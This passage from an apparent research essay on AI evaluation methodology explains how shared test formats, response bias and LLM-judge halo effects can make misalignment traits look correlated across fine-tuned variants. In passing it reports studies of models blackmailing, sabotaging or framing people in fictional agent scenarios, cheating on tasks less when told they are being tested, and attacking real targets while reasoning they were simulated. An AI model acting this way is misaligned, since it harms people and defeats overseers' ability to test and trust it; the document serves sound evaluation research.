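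Using the same test format can make unrelated traits look correlated. Suppose two traits are unrelated across variants and each has a variance of 1. The test format adds the same influence to both scores, with a variance of 0.5. Each score then has a variance of 1.5, and their covariance is 0.5 because they share only the format's influence. The correlation is 0.5 / 1.5, or about 0.33.

A shared test format can also hide a real relation between traits. If the traits' own covariance were −0.5 and the format added 0.5, the two would cancel and the scores would not correlate.

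Like drift, the influence matters only if it differs between variants. Adding more prompts in the same format does not average it out.

### Six influences that tests can share

| Influence | How it can affect two traits at once | What researchers can do |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording | Both tests use the same instructions or kind of scenario, and some variants react to it | Use several wordings, and different scenarios for each trait |
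| Answer order | A variant favours the first option | Randomise the order |
| Tendency to agree | A variant agrees with statements whatever their content | Include statements where agreeing lowers the trait score |
| Refusal style | A variant refuses less often, so it has more chances to misbehave | Report refusals separately |
| Answer length | Longer answers have more room for any trait to appear | Record length, or compare answers of similar length |
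| Awareness of being tested | A variant behaves differently when it recognises a test | Vary how obvious the test is |

Answer length can have a large effect on trait scores. Suppose each sentence has a 1% chance of showing a given trait. A ten-sentence answer then has about a 10% chance of showing it, and a fifty-sentence answer about 40%. A variant that writes longer answers would score higher on every trait of this kind.

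Shared scenarios are easy to miss. If the sycophancy and power-seeking tests are both set in offices, a variant fine-tuned on business advice may behave unusually in both. The two traits would then seem to vary together, but only in office scenarios.

### Separating a trait from a habit of answering

Personality questionnaires usually contain both forward-keyed statements, where agreeing raises the trait score, and reverse-keyed statements, where agreeing lowers it. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed. A neurotic person agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, while someone who agrees with everything agrees with both.

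Language models often agree with both a statement and its opposite. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023), GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 all tended to do this, while the average tendency among about a million people was close to zero.

The direction of such a habit can be hard to establish. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models questions about legal texts in several wordings, including "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" Braun compared each wording with a neutral choice between two labels and concluded that, in English, the models lean towards "no", whatever "no" means in the question. Comparing the two wordings with each other instead shows a lean towards "yes" in four of the five models. A consistent model would say yes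 to exactly one of the two, so half of its answers would be "yes". The share was 49% for GPT-4o and 60% to 65% for the other four.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, used the two kinds of statement to measure how much of the difference between models comes from such habits. They gave 56 chat-tuned models 29 tests of personality and attitudes to risk. They assume that a respondent's answers depend on a trait level θ, a response bias b and noise. If m is the midpoint of the scale, the average answers should be

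forward-keyed: θ + b

reverse-keyed: 2m − θ + b

The bias moves both averages in the same direction, while the trait moves them in opposite directions. Adding m to half the difference between the averages therefore gives the trait level θ, and subtracting m from half their sum gives the bias b. On a scale from 1 to 5, where m is 3, a model with averages of 4.5 and 2.5 has a trait level of 4 and a bias of 0.5 towards agreeing.

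The same reasoning works for a whole group. Respondents' forward and reverse averages would correlate at −1 if they differed only in the trait, and at +1 if they differed only in bias. If the correlation is ρ, bias accounts for a share (1 + ρ) / 2 of the variation.

Meyer and colleagues calculated this share for a 300-statement personality questionnaire. For neuroticism, ρ was −0.82 among 20,993 people and +0.68 among the 56 models, so bias accounted for 9% of the variation between people and 84% of the variation between models. Across all five personality traits, the shares were 9–16% for people and 81–90% for models. Five of the models gave the same answer to every statement. Without them, the same formula gives about 78–87% for models, so they don't explain the result.

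Some models leaned towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end, so a general tendency to please the user can't explain the bias. Larger open-weight models were only slightly less biased than smaller ones. The ten proprietary models were less biased than the open-weight models, though still more biased than people on most traits.

Tests also looked reliable because of consistent bias rather than a consistent trait. Across the 29 tests, the average correlation between the items in a test fell steeply as the share of reverse-keyed items rose (r = −0.95). Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of reliability, was between 0.85 and 0.96 when nearly all the items were forward-keyed, but around zero or below when half were reverse-keyed.

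The problem also occurs outside questionnaires. Some of the 29 tests asked models to choose between gambles. If the risky gamble is always option B, a model that favours B looks like a risk-taker. Meyer and colleagues found the same loss of reliability on these tasks when the risky option was sometimes A and sometimes B. Any test with fixed options needs its option order balanced in this way.

### What response bias does to trait correlations

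If a share p of a test's items is reverse-keyed, and the researcher reverses the scores on those items before averaging, the trait score is θ + (1 − 2p)b. The bias cancels when half the items are reverse-keyed. The table below uses the earlier example of two unrelated traits, each with a variance of 1. It assumes that each variant has the same bias on both tests, and that this bias has a variance of 0.5 across variants.

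| Reverse-keyed items in test A | Reverse-keyed items in test B | Correlation between scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.33 |
| A quarter | A quarter | 0.11 |
| Half | Any share | 0 |
| None | All | −0.33 |

Researchers can therefore create a positive or negative correlation between unrelated traits just by choosing which statements to include. An unbalanced questionnaire gives weak evidence that two traits are related unless the researchers also measure the bias.

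Meyer and colleagues compared unrelated models in their default state, so their percentages may not apply to fine-tuned variants. Training for a trait should increase the real differences between variants. If bias starts at 84% of the variation, and fine-tuning makes the trait variance ten times larger without changing the bias, the bias share falls to 34%. But fine-tuning could also change the bias, for example if the training data contains many one-word agreements.

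A model writing a free-form reply to a user has no scale or labelled option to favour, so it can't show this kind of bias. Its scores may still depend on the reply's length, whether the model refuses, the choice of scenario and the judge. Researchers have to measure the same traits in more than one way to find out how much each method contributes.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a design for this, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. Researchers measure at least two traits by at least two methods and correlate every score with every other. The invented example below uses sycophancy and power-seeking, each measured by a questionnaire and in conversations, across 80 variants. The diagonal contains the reliability of each measure.

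| | Sycophancy, questionnaire | Power-seeking, questionnaire | Sycophancy, conversation | Power-seeking, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, questionnaire | (0.80) | | | |
| Power-seeking, questionnaire | 0.52 | (0.80) | | |
| Sycophancy, conversation | 0.49 | 0.15 | (0.80) | |
| Power-seeking, conversation | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.38 | (0.80) |

The correlations between two measures of the same trait, here 0.49 for both traits, are the validity correlations. Campbell and Fiske's main criteria compare them with the rest of the matrix:

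1. **The validity correlations should be clearly above zero.** With 80 independent variants, a correlation above about 0.22 is significant at the 5% level, so both traits pass.
2. **They should exceed the correlations between different traits measured by different methods.** Those are both 0.15, so both traits pass again.
3. **They should exceed the correlations between different traits measured by the same method.** The 0.49 is above the 0.38 for conversations but below the 0.52 for questionnaires, so both traits fail.

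Two questionnaires about different traits agree more than two tests of the same trait do, so the 0.52 probably overstates how closely sycophancy and power-seeking are related. A fourth criterion is that the traits show the same pattern of relations whichever methods the researchers use. Checking this requires at least three traits.

The matrix also provides a better estimate of the relation. The correlation of 0.15 between traits measured by different methods contains no shared format, but it is too low, because each test measures its trait imperfectly. The validity correlations reflect the same imperfections. If the methods' influences are unrelated to each other and to the traits, the correlation between the traits is

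√[(0.15 × 0.15) / (0.49 × 0.49)] ≈ 0.3

The numerator contains the two correlations between different traits measured by different methods, and the denominator contains the two validity correlations. A researcher using only questionnaires would have reported 0.52, and one using only conversations would have reported 0.38.

### Agreement between methods in language models

Early personality research on language models used this design, but with two very similar methods. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues gave 18 models two personality questionnaires. They varied the prompts, for example by asking the model to answer as someone who likes to remodel homes. For each model, they then correlated the two sets of scores across 1,250 prompt combinations. Scores for the same trait correlated at about 0.90 in the best models and near zero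 in models without instruction tuning.

Both tests asked the model to rate short statements on a scale, so a consistent response bias could raise the agreement between them. The correlations also measure how one model's answers vary with the prompt and don't show whether models with higher scores behave differently.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared models' questionnaire answers with their behaviour. Each model answered a 300-item questionnaire 30 times. The items were about habits that chatbots have, such as refusing too often or adding disclaimers, and the answers formed five traits: responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity. Each model also replied to 20 everyday prompts, five times each. Three LLM judges rated all 2,500 replies for the same five traits, and 151 people rated a sample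 of them.

The models' descriptions of themselves barely matched their behaviour. Across the five traits, self-reports and human ratings correlated at 0.09 on average, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. The human ratings correlated at 0.51 with the judges' ratings, so they weren't just noise. For guardedness, which people rated most reliably, the correlation with self-reports was −0.14. Verbosity was the partial exception at 0.40, but its interval also included zero, and self-reported verbosity hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12).

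The questionnaire had high internal consistency, with an alpha of at least 0.93 for every trait. It also included reverse-keyed items but still didn't predict behaviour, so balancing the statements isn't enough to ensure that a self-report does. Even within the questionnaire, direct statements and multiple-choice scenarios about the same tendency ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07.

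For responsiveness, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the LLM judges' ratings but only 0.18 with human ratings. Self-reports and LLM judges both depend on language models, so they may share an influence that doesn't affect human raters. The difference between the correlations was only just significant (p = 0.04), and the p-value wasn't corrected for testing several traits.

Agreement was much higher in a study of simulated users, which are models instructed to act as a particular person. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) measured six personality traits, such as respectfulness and creative imagination, with a questionnaire, a choice between actions in everyday situations, and free-form answers that a judge scored. The models played 75 well-known people and fictional characters from the Personality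 Database website, and 100 users from each of two collections of real chatbot conversations, WildChat and LMSYS.

Zhang and colleagues checked Campbell and Fiske's three main criteria for each trait and each pair of methods:

| Criterion | Personality Database | WildChat | LMSYS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity correlation above zero | 99% | | |
| Above different traits, different methods | 79% | | |
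| Above different traits, same method | 71% | | |
| All three | 68% | 75% | 63% |

They reported separate results for each criterion only for the Personality Database. The third criterion failed most often. In 29% of the tests, the correlation between two different traits measured by one method was at least as high as the validity correlation. Pass rates varied greatly by trait. Respectfulness and emotional volatility passed every test, while creative imagination met the third criterion in only 18% of its tests.

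The average validity correlation for the Personality Database was 0.73, far above Contreras's 0.09. One likely reason is that Zhang and colleagues' personas differed widely, while Contreras compared ordinary assistants. Another is that the model saw the same information about the persona in all three tests. In one condition, this included the person's trait scores, which the model could follow in every format.

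Fine-tuned variants fall between these two cases. Like a persona, trait training creates real differences, but the prompt doesn't describe the trait. The validity correlations for fine-tuned variants could therefore be high or low, so researchers need to measure them.

### Applying the design to shifts

Hunter and colleagues tested their 24 traits with written questions and used one main judge, so their data can't show how much of the spillover depends on that method. A study designed to find out could measure four traits in questionnaires, conversations and agent tasks, in which the model takes actions with tools such as a file system or an email account. The steps would be:

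1. Write separate prompts for each trait and each method, so that no two of the twelve tests use the same scenario.
2. Balance forward- and reverse-keyed statements, and randomise the order of any fixed options.
3. Run all twelve tests on the starting model and every variant, and calculate the shifts.
4. Correlate the twelve columns of shifts across variants.
5. Check the criteria, and then compare how closely two traits correlate within one method and across different methods.

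Twelve columns produce 66 correlations. Of these, 12 are between measurements of the same trait by different methods (validity correlations), 18 are between different traits measured by the same method, and 36 are between different traits measured by different methods. The last group is the most useful for judging whether two traits vary together, because it excludes influences specific to one format.

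The format of the training data may also affect the scores. If researchers train every variant on conversations, fine-tuning may shift scores on conversation tests more than scores on questionnaires, whatever the trait. They can check this by training some variants for the same trait on documents or agent tasks.

A validity correlation can be low even when a test is good. A variant may flatter users in conversation but behave normally when it works alone as an agent. In that case, "sycophancy" covers two traits, and researchers should report them separately.

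*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes such a gap at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, almost all of its standard safety data was ordinary chats. This had been enough for models that people mainly used for chat, but Claude 4 still misbehaved in some agent tasks.

Kutasov and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 in three fictional scenarios in which an AI agent could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It misbehaved in 22% of cases on average. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well reduced this to 15%. When the example responses also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%.

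However, training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Someone who tested the model only on the three scenarios could have concluded that its behaviour had improved in general. The scenarios measure different kinds of misbehaviour, but they all place an AI with a strong goal in an ethical dilemma, so a model can learn how to respond to that kind of story.

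Training on a different dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, improved results on both kinds of test. This dataset had about 3 million tokens, but it improved results on the three scenarios as much as the largest set of test-like scenarios, which had 85 million. The resulting model also did better in an older version of the audit. Because these tests looked quite different from the training data, the improvement is much better evidence of a change in the underlying trait than gains from training on test-like scenarios.

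Using several methods doesn't remove influences that affect all of them. Drift, lost capability and a model's awareness that it is being tested can each change scores in questionnaires, conversations and agent tasks at once.

### Awareness of being tested

Suppose three variants recognise a test in 0%, 50% and 100% of cases. Each of two unrelated bad traits appears in 20% of responses when the variant doesn't recognise the test, and never when it does. Both traits then have rates of 20%, 10% and 0%, so they correlate perfectly across the variants. Changing the format won't remove this correlation if each variant recognises every format equally often.

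Variants can differ in how well they recognise tests. Baek and colleagues, for example, found signs that sycophancy training made some models better at it. This affects correlations between traits only if recognising a test also changes a model's behaviour, and recent evidence suggests that it does in some models.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two Anthropic models a task on which they could cheat, with and without one extra sentence at the start of the prompt. The sentence told the model that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour.

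| Model | Cheating without the sentence | Cheating with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

One sentence doubled the gap between the two models, from 23 to 46 percentage points. The result comes from a single task, and peralice describes it as tentative.

In its own tests, Anthropic looks for test awareness inside the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that these tests connected test awareness to a choice the model made in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

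A model's belief that it is being tested may affect different traits in opposite directions. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) investigated a security test in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, report that in simulated repeats the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. Believing that a situation isn't real could make a model more willing to attack, while believing that someone is grading its honesty could make it cheat less. Differences in test awareness across variants could then produce a negative correlation between attacking and cheating.

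Researchers could try to adjust for awareness as they would for capability, using how often each variant mentions being tested, but what a model writes about being tested may not be the reason for its behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model writes in its reasoning that the situation is simulated.

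Models' awareness of being tested may also become harder to measure. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening in pre-release tests. Monitors typically read a model's reasoning as well as its actions. If the reasoning reveals less, counting how often a variant mentions being tested will miss more cases.

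A better approach is therefore to change awareness experimentally, by running every test twice on every variant, once with a sentence like peralice's and once without, and calculating how much each trait score changes. If deception and power-seeking scores fall most in the same variants, sensitivity to being tested probably contributes to the correlation between the two traits. Variants that already recognise the test without the sentence will change little, so the comparison works best with prompts that closely resemble real use.

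## Do language model judges create correlations between traits?

Changing the test format doesn't help if the same LLM judge grades every test and is harsh on some responses across all of them. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described this problem in human raters in 1920. Army officers had rated their men on physique, intelligence, leadership and character, and the ratings correlated more highly and more evenly than seemed plausible for such different qualities. Thorndike called this the halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression, or view of one trait, affects the ratings of other traits.

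If a judge's sycophancy and deception scores correlate, there are three possible reasons:

- The traits really occur together. A response that praises a bad plan may also hide its risks.
- The rubrics overlap. If one penalises agreeing with false claims and the other penalises false statements, a single sentence can raise both scores.
- The judge's impression spreads. It may rate a gushing response as deceptive even though every statement in it is true.

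Even a modest halo effect can produce a sizeable correlation. Suppose the two traits are unrelated across variants and each has a variance of 1. If the judge adds 30% of a variant's sycophancy to its deception score, the scores correlate at 0.3 / √1.09, or 0.29. If the judge also adds 30% of the variant's deception to its sycophancy score, the correlation is 0.6 / 1.09, or 0.55. Using more prompts doesn't reduce the correlation, because a sycophantic variant flatters on most of them.

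Using separate prompts for each trait doesn't prevent this either. Hunter and colleagues score each trait on its own questions, but a variant trained to flatter will probably also flatter when it answers the power-seeking questions, and the judge may give it higher power-seeking scores because of the flattery.

### Measuring halo in essay grading

Sunkavalli's *LLM Judges as Raters* contains the most detailed measurement of halo in LLM judges. Twelve judges scored 977 Portuguese-language school essays three times each on the five skills assessed in Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data.

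Raw correlations between the skills reveal little about halo, because good writers tend to do well on all five. Sunkavalli therefore used a statistical model to predict each score. If P_k is the probability of a score in category k, then

ln(P_k / P_{k−1}) = θ − α − δ − g − τ_k

Here θ is the essay's quality, α the judge's severity and δ the difficulty of the skill. The term g adjusts for the round of scoring, and τ_k for how hard it is to reach category k. The residual is the actual score minus the predicted one. Residual halo is the correlation between two skills' residuals, averaged over the ten pairs of skills. It is high when a judge scores some essays above their predicted scores on every skill and others below.

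Residual halo averaged 0.26, ranging from 0.15 for two Claude Sonnet models to 0.49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. Sunkavalli first compared these figures with those for trained human raters on two sets of English essays. The human average was 0.15, so the judges seemed to have more halo, although the essays, languages and skills all differed.

Eleven judges then scored the same English essays as the humans, on the same traits, and Sunkavalli fitted one model to all the scores for each set. The comparison reversed:

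| Essay set | Judges: median (range) | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 (0.07–0.36) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 (0.27–0.58) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

In the first comparison, the human raters' residual halo had been only 0.00 to 0.07 on set 7 and 0.26 on set 8. It probably increased because the meaning of "quality" changed. When a model includes only the two humans, any impression they share counts as quality. Adding eleven judges makes quality mostly reflect the judges' consensus, so an impression that only the humans share counts as halo. Sunkavalli considers it unresolved whether judges or humans have more halo.

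Residual halo also leaves out any impression that all the raters share, because the model counts it as quality. Moreover, grammar and argument are both parts of good writing, while sycophancy and power-seeking may have nothing in common. The essay figures therefore don't show how large the halo is in a trait study, although researchers could use the same method to measure it.

### Sycophancy and truthfulness in Gemini models

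An audit of Gemini models shows that a correlation is hard to interpret when one judge gives both scores. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) tested eight models from three generations on 350 prompts that invited flattery, agreement with false claims or help with unethical plans. Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview scored each of the 8,830 responses from 1 to 5 on sycophancy, untruthfulness and failure to refuse. It gave all three scores in one call, and Keough repeated the call three times.

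Sycophancy and untruthfulness correlated at 0.40 across responses. Keough calls this an "alignment tax", meaning that a model becomes less accurate when it is more sycophantic. The correlation was 0.30 in the oldest generation and 0.50 in the newest.

However, 94% of the responses had the lowest possible untruthfulness score, so the correlation depends on the other 6%, about 530 responses. Keough did not check any facts independently. The rubrics also overlap, so a response that endorses a false claim can score badly on both by definition. The worst truthfulness score is for a response that "invents facts or agrees with user errors", and the worst sycophancy score is for one that enthusiastically validates a false or harmful premise.

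Keough acknowledges that the data can't separate a halo effect from a real link between traits. Even if the link is real, it holds across responses and may not hold across fine-tuned variants.

### When separate criteria collapse into one

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that LLM judges often conflate different qualities, such as fluency and relevance. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) found an extreme case in Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions. Four judges compared models' answers with a baseline on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and gave an overall verdict. Most rank correlations between the criteria were above 0.93, so the separate ratings contained little more information than a single rating.

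The halo effect may not be the only cause of the correlations, since a more capable model may really write answers that are more correct, more complete and better styled. Also, if one overall impression determined every rating, the ratings on the five criteria should predict the overall verdict well. They explained 74% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, but only about 10% in DeepSeek-R1-32B's when it did not reason first.

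The judges gave all their ratings in one call. When Feuer and colleagues requested each criterion in a separate call, the scores changed considerably but the models stayed in much the same order. Separate calls may therefore do little to reduce the correlations between traits across variants, because those correlations depend on that order.

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results for separate calls in *JudgeProfile*. They had 21 judges compare 50,013 pairs of responses on 87 attributes, one per call, and also choose the better response overall. Judges agreed about the attributes 85.9% of the time when they preferred opposite responses overall, compared with 91.9% when they preferred the same one. These figures exclude two judges whose answers depended heavily on the order of the responses. If overall preferences strongly influenced judgments of the attributes, judges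 with opposite preferences should have disagreed about the attributes more often.

Agreement varied widely around the average. When judges preferred different responses, they agreed 91.5% of the time about harmfulness but only 64.2% of the time about factual accuracy. Their preferences may have affected their judgements of accuracy, or the other way round.

### Changing one trait at a time

To separate halo from real co-occurrence, researchers can edit a response so that only one trait changes, then see whether its scores on other traits move. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, used 18 types of edit, each aimed at one aspect of text quality, and found that LLM judges do confuse criteria. A version for sycophancy and deception could work like this:

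1. Collect responses from several variants.
2. Add flattery to each response without changing any factual statement.
3. Make a second version with the same amount of neutral text added, to control for length.
4. Make a third version in which a true statement becomes a knowingly false one, in the same tone.
5. Have people read the rubrics and confirm which traits each edit should affect.
6. Give the originals and all three versions to the judge, and compare the scores.

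Suppose the average changes are as follows:

| Edit | Sycophancy score | Deception score |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | +1 | +1 |
| Flattery | +41 | +13 |
| False statement | +1 | +31 |

Flattery raises the sycophancy score by 40 points and the deception score by 12, after subtracting the effect of neutral text. The leak from sycophancy to deception is 12 / 40, or 0.3, and there is no leak in the other direction. In the earlier example, a one-way leak of this size made two unrelated traits correlate at 0.29. If the leak is similar across variants, researchers can subtract 0.3 times each variant's sycophancy score from its deception score and calculate the correlation again.

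The human check in step 5 distinguishes halo effects from overlap between rubrics. Some people consider insincere praise a form of deception. If the deception rubric also counts it, the judge is right to raise the deception score, and researchers need to change the rubric or accept that the two traits share some content.

Step 4 matters because a judge that gave every response the same deception score would show no leak. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, prove that a judge's stability under irrelevant edits does not constrain how sensitive it is to relevant ones. They tested seven judges on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. With cutoffs chosen to keep verdicts stable, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of irrelevant edits but changed it after only 31.9% of relevant ones. Human annotators, not another model, decided which edits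 were relevant.

Hunter and colleagues did something similar when they scored every reference answer on every other trait. But their strong and weak answers were not minimal edits of each other, so they could differ in many ways. If a strong power-seeking answer also scores higher on narcissism, it may really be more narcissistic, or its power-seeking may have raised the judge's narcissism score (a halo effect).

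### Why two judges can agree and both be wrong

Hunter and colleagues' second judge, Claude Haiku 5.5, re-scored 50 responses for each trait using the same prompts as the first. The two judges' scores correlated at 0.92 overall, and the judges agreed 98% of the time on whether a response gave any evidence of the trait.

This is good evidence that the scores don't depend on one judge's quirks, but it doesn't rule out a halo effect that both judges share. In the invented example below, two traits are unrelated, and each score has a variance of 1. Part of this variance may come from an impression that affects both judges and both traits equally.

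| | Variance from the trait | From the shared impression | From each judge's own error | Agreement between judges | Correlation between the two traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No halo | 0.92 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0 |
| Shared halo | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.32 |

The judges agree equally well in both cases, but in the second case the traits appear related only because of halo. Scoring each trait with a different judge would still give a correlation of 0.32.

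Judges make many of the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three LLM judges, including GPT-5.6 Luna, with a model called Jev, which returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. On all seven sets of responses rated mainly on ordered scales, the judges agreed more with each other than with human ratings. When Jev was confidently wrong, the LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with an expected 50.3% if their errors were independent. Noise in the human ratings could explain some of this, and the study doesn't show that a halo effect caused the shared errors.

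In Hunter and colleagues' check, both judges also read the same rubrics, so any overlap between the rubrics would affect both. The overall correlation of 0.92 covers all 24 traits at once, so some of it may come from both judges scoring some traits high and others low, which doesn't show how well they distinguish responses within a trait.

A second judge can still help detect halo that is specific to one judge. If two traits correlate at 0.5 when the same judge scores both, but at 0.3 when different judges score them, the difference suggests that each judge's own impression adds to the correlation. This is a multitrait-multimethod design with judges as the methods. The 0.3 may still include halo that the judges share, so the editing test remains necessary.

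### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | What it can reduce | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the model's identity | The effect of a variant's name or training label | Almost free, but the writing style may reveal the model |
| Score one trait per call | The effect of one trait's score on the next | More calls, and the judge still reads the whole response |
| Use different judges for different traits | Halo specific to one judge | More calibration, and shared halo remains |
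| Compare with human ratings | Undetected errors by the judge | Expensive, and people have halos too |
| Write narrower rubrics | Overlap between traits | Researchers must re-score every variant |

*The Silent Judge* reports that GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash relied on superficial cues in the prompt when comparing answers, and did not acknowledge this. A label such as "power-seeking variant" could similarly raise a response's scores on several bad traits, so the judge should not see such labels.

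In Sunkavalli's test on six cheaper judges, scoring each skill in a separate call roughly halved the median residual halo, from 0.31 to 0.16, but took five times as many calls. Scoring 24 traits this way on the same responses would take 24 times as many, although Rao and Callison-Burch found that cost rises far less than the number of calls. Large studies can still need a great many calls, such as the 182.7 million that Cao and colleagues' 87 attributes required.

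If different judges score different traits, each judge has to score every variant on its assigned trait, because judges differ in severity. In Sunkavalli's audit, the judges' average scores for the same essays spanned 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. Using several judges protects against changes to any one of them. All five version changes Sunkavalli studied altered severity, by up to 133 points. If a provider updated a study's only judge halfway through, every trait score would shift for the remaining variants, which would make the traits correlate. Re-scoring a fixed set of responses at intervals can reveal such a change.

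Calibrating judges on 100 human-scored essays reduced their average error from 191 points to 160, but calibration mainly corrects how harshly they score, not halo. Human ratings would be a better check for halo if different people rated each trait, because people may also let their rating of one trait influence another. In Keough's study, five people rated 73 responses, and their scores for sycophancy and failure to refuse correlated at 0.71. The judge's scores for the same responses correlated at 0.07. The panel was small and far from independent, consisting of Keough, three family members and one other person. Human preferences can also follow superficial features. Chen and colleagues could predict 67.4% of the human votes in a popular benchmark from the surface form of the answers alone.

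**Narrower rubrics.** A sycophancy rubric could cover only praise and deference, leaving false statements to the truthfulness rubric. But rewriting a rubric can change the whole scale. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) found that more detailed prompts made judges up to 28.9 percentage points less lenient when classifying answers as correct or incorrect. Researchers therefore have to re-score the starting model and every variant with the new rubric. Describing only some points on a scale can also make it coarser. Keough's sycophancy rubric described scores of 1, 3 and 5, and four judges gave a 2 or a 4 in less than 4% of their votes.

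## How many dimensions describe the shifts?

A battery of 24 traits produces 276 correlations, too many to interpret one pair at a time. Factor analysis models these correlations using a few unobserved dimensions, called factors. For example, if sycophancy, boasting and power-seeking rise together across variants, a single factor might summarise all three. A trait's loading on a factor is the strength and direction of its relation to that factor.

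If all kinds of misbehaviour shifted together as one factor, a single overall misalignment rate would describe a variant fairly well. But if deception were a separate factor, a variant could become much more deceptive while its overall rate hardly changed.

### The factor model

Researchers first standardise the shifts, so that every trait has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across variants. With k factors, a variant's score on trait j is then

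z_j = λ_j1 · f_1 + … + λ_jk · f_k + u_j

Each f is the variant's position on one factor, and each λ is the trait's loading on that factor. The last term, u_j, is unique to the trait and includes measurement noise. If the factors are uncorrelated, you can predict the correlation between two traits by multiplying their loadings on each factor and adding the products. With one factor, traits with loadings of 0.8 and 0.5 should correlate at 0.4. The sum of a trait's squared loadings is the share of its variance that the factors explain.

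Principal component analysis, the usual way to estimate general capability, has no unique term. It finds the weighted sum of the traits that varies most, using weights whose squares add up to 1. It then finds the sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The variances of these sums are the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, and they add up to the number of traits.

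Suppose three traits all correlate with each other at 0.6. The first component weights them equally, at 1/√3 each, so its variance is (3 + 6 × 0.6) / 3 = 2.2. The other two components each have a variance of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The first component therefore accounts for 2.2 / 3, or 73%, of the total variance.

Factor analysis gives a lower figure, 60% of the variance. A single factor on which every trait loads at √0.6, or about 0.77, reproduces all three correlations exactly. The first principal component explains 73% because it also includes some of each trait's unique variance.

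Researchers don't know the unique variance in advance, so they estimate it in steps. One method replaces the 1s on the diagonal of the correlation matrix with a first guess at each trait's shared variance. The guess is the fraction of its variance that the other traits predict, which is 0.45 here. The largest eigenvalue of the new matrix is 0.45 + 1.2 = 1.65, which implies a shared variance of 1.65 / 3 = 0.55 for each trait. Repeating the calculation with 0.55 on the diagonal gives 0.58, and further repeats approach 0.6.

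### Choosing the number of factors

An old rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1. It keeps too many, because chance correlations push some eigenvalues above 1 even when no traits are related. With 19 unrelated traits and 80 variants, about eight eigenvalues would exceed 1, and the largest would typically be about 2.

Parallel analysis allows for this:

1. Calculate the eigenvalues of the real data.
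2. Generate several hundred random datasets with the same numbers of rows and columns, and calculate their eigenvalues.
3. Compare the largest real eigenvalue with the 95th percentile of the largest random ones, then do the same for the second largest, and so on.
4. Stop at the first real eigenvalue that falls below its random counterpart, and keep only the factors before it.

### Rotation

Many sets of loadings fit the same correlations equally well. In the invented example below, both sets imply a correlation of 0.65 between sycophancy and boasting, 0.65 between deception and hallucination, and 0.33 for every other pair.

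| | Unrotated: factor 1 | Unrotated: factor 2 | Rotated: factor 1 | Rotated: factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| Boasting | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| Deception | 0.70 | −0.40 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Hallucination | 0.70 | −0.40 | 0.21 | 0.78 |

The unrotated solution looks like one general dimension plus a smaller contrast between two kinds of misbehaviour, but after rotation the same data looks like two separate dimensions. The most common rotation, varimax, makes the squared loadings within each factor vary as much as possible, so each factor tends to have a few high loadings and many low ones. This makes the factors easier to name, but the data alone can't show that the rotated version is the true one.

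### Comparing factors between models

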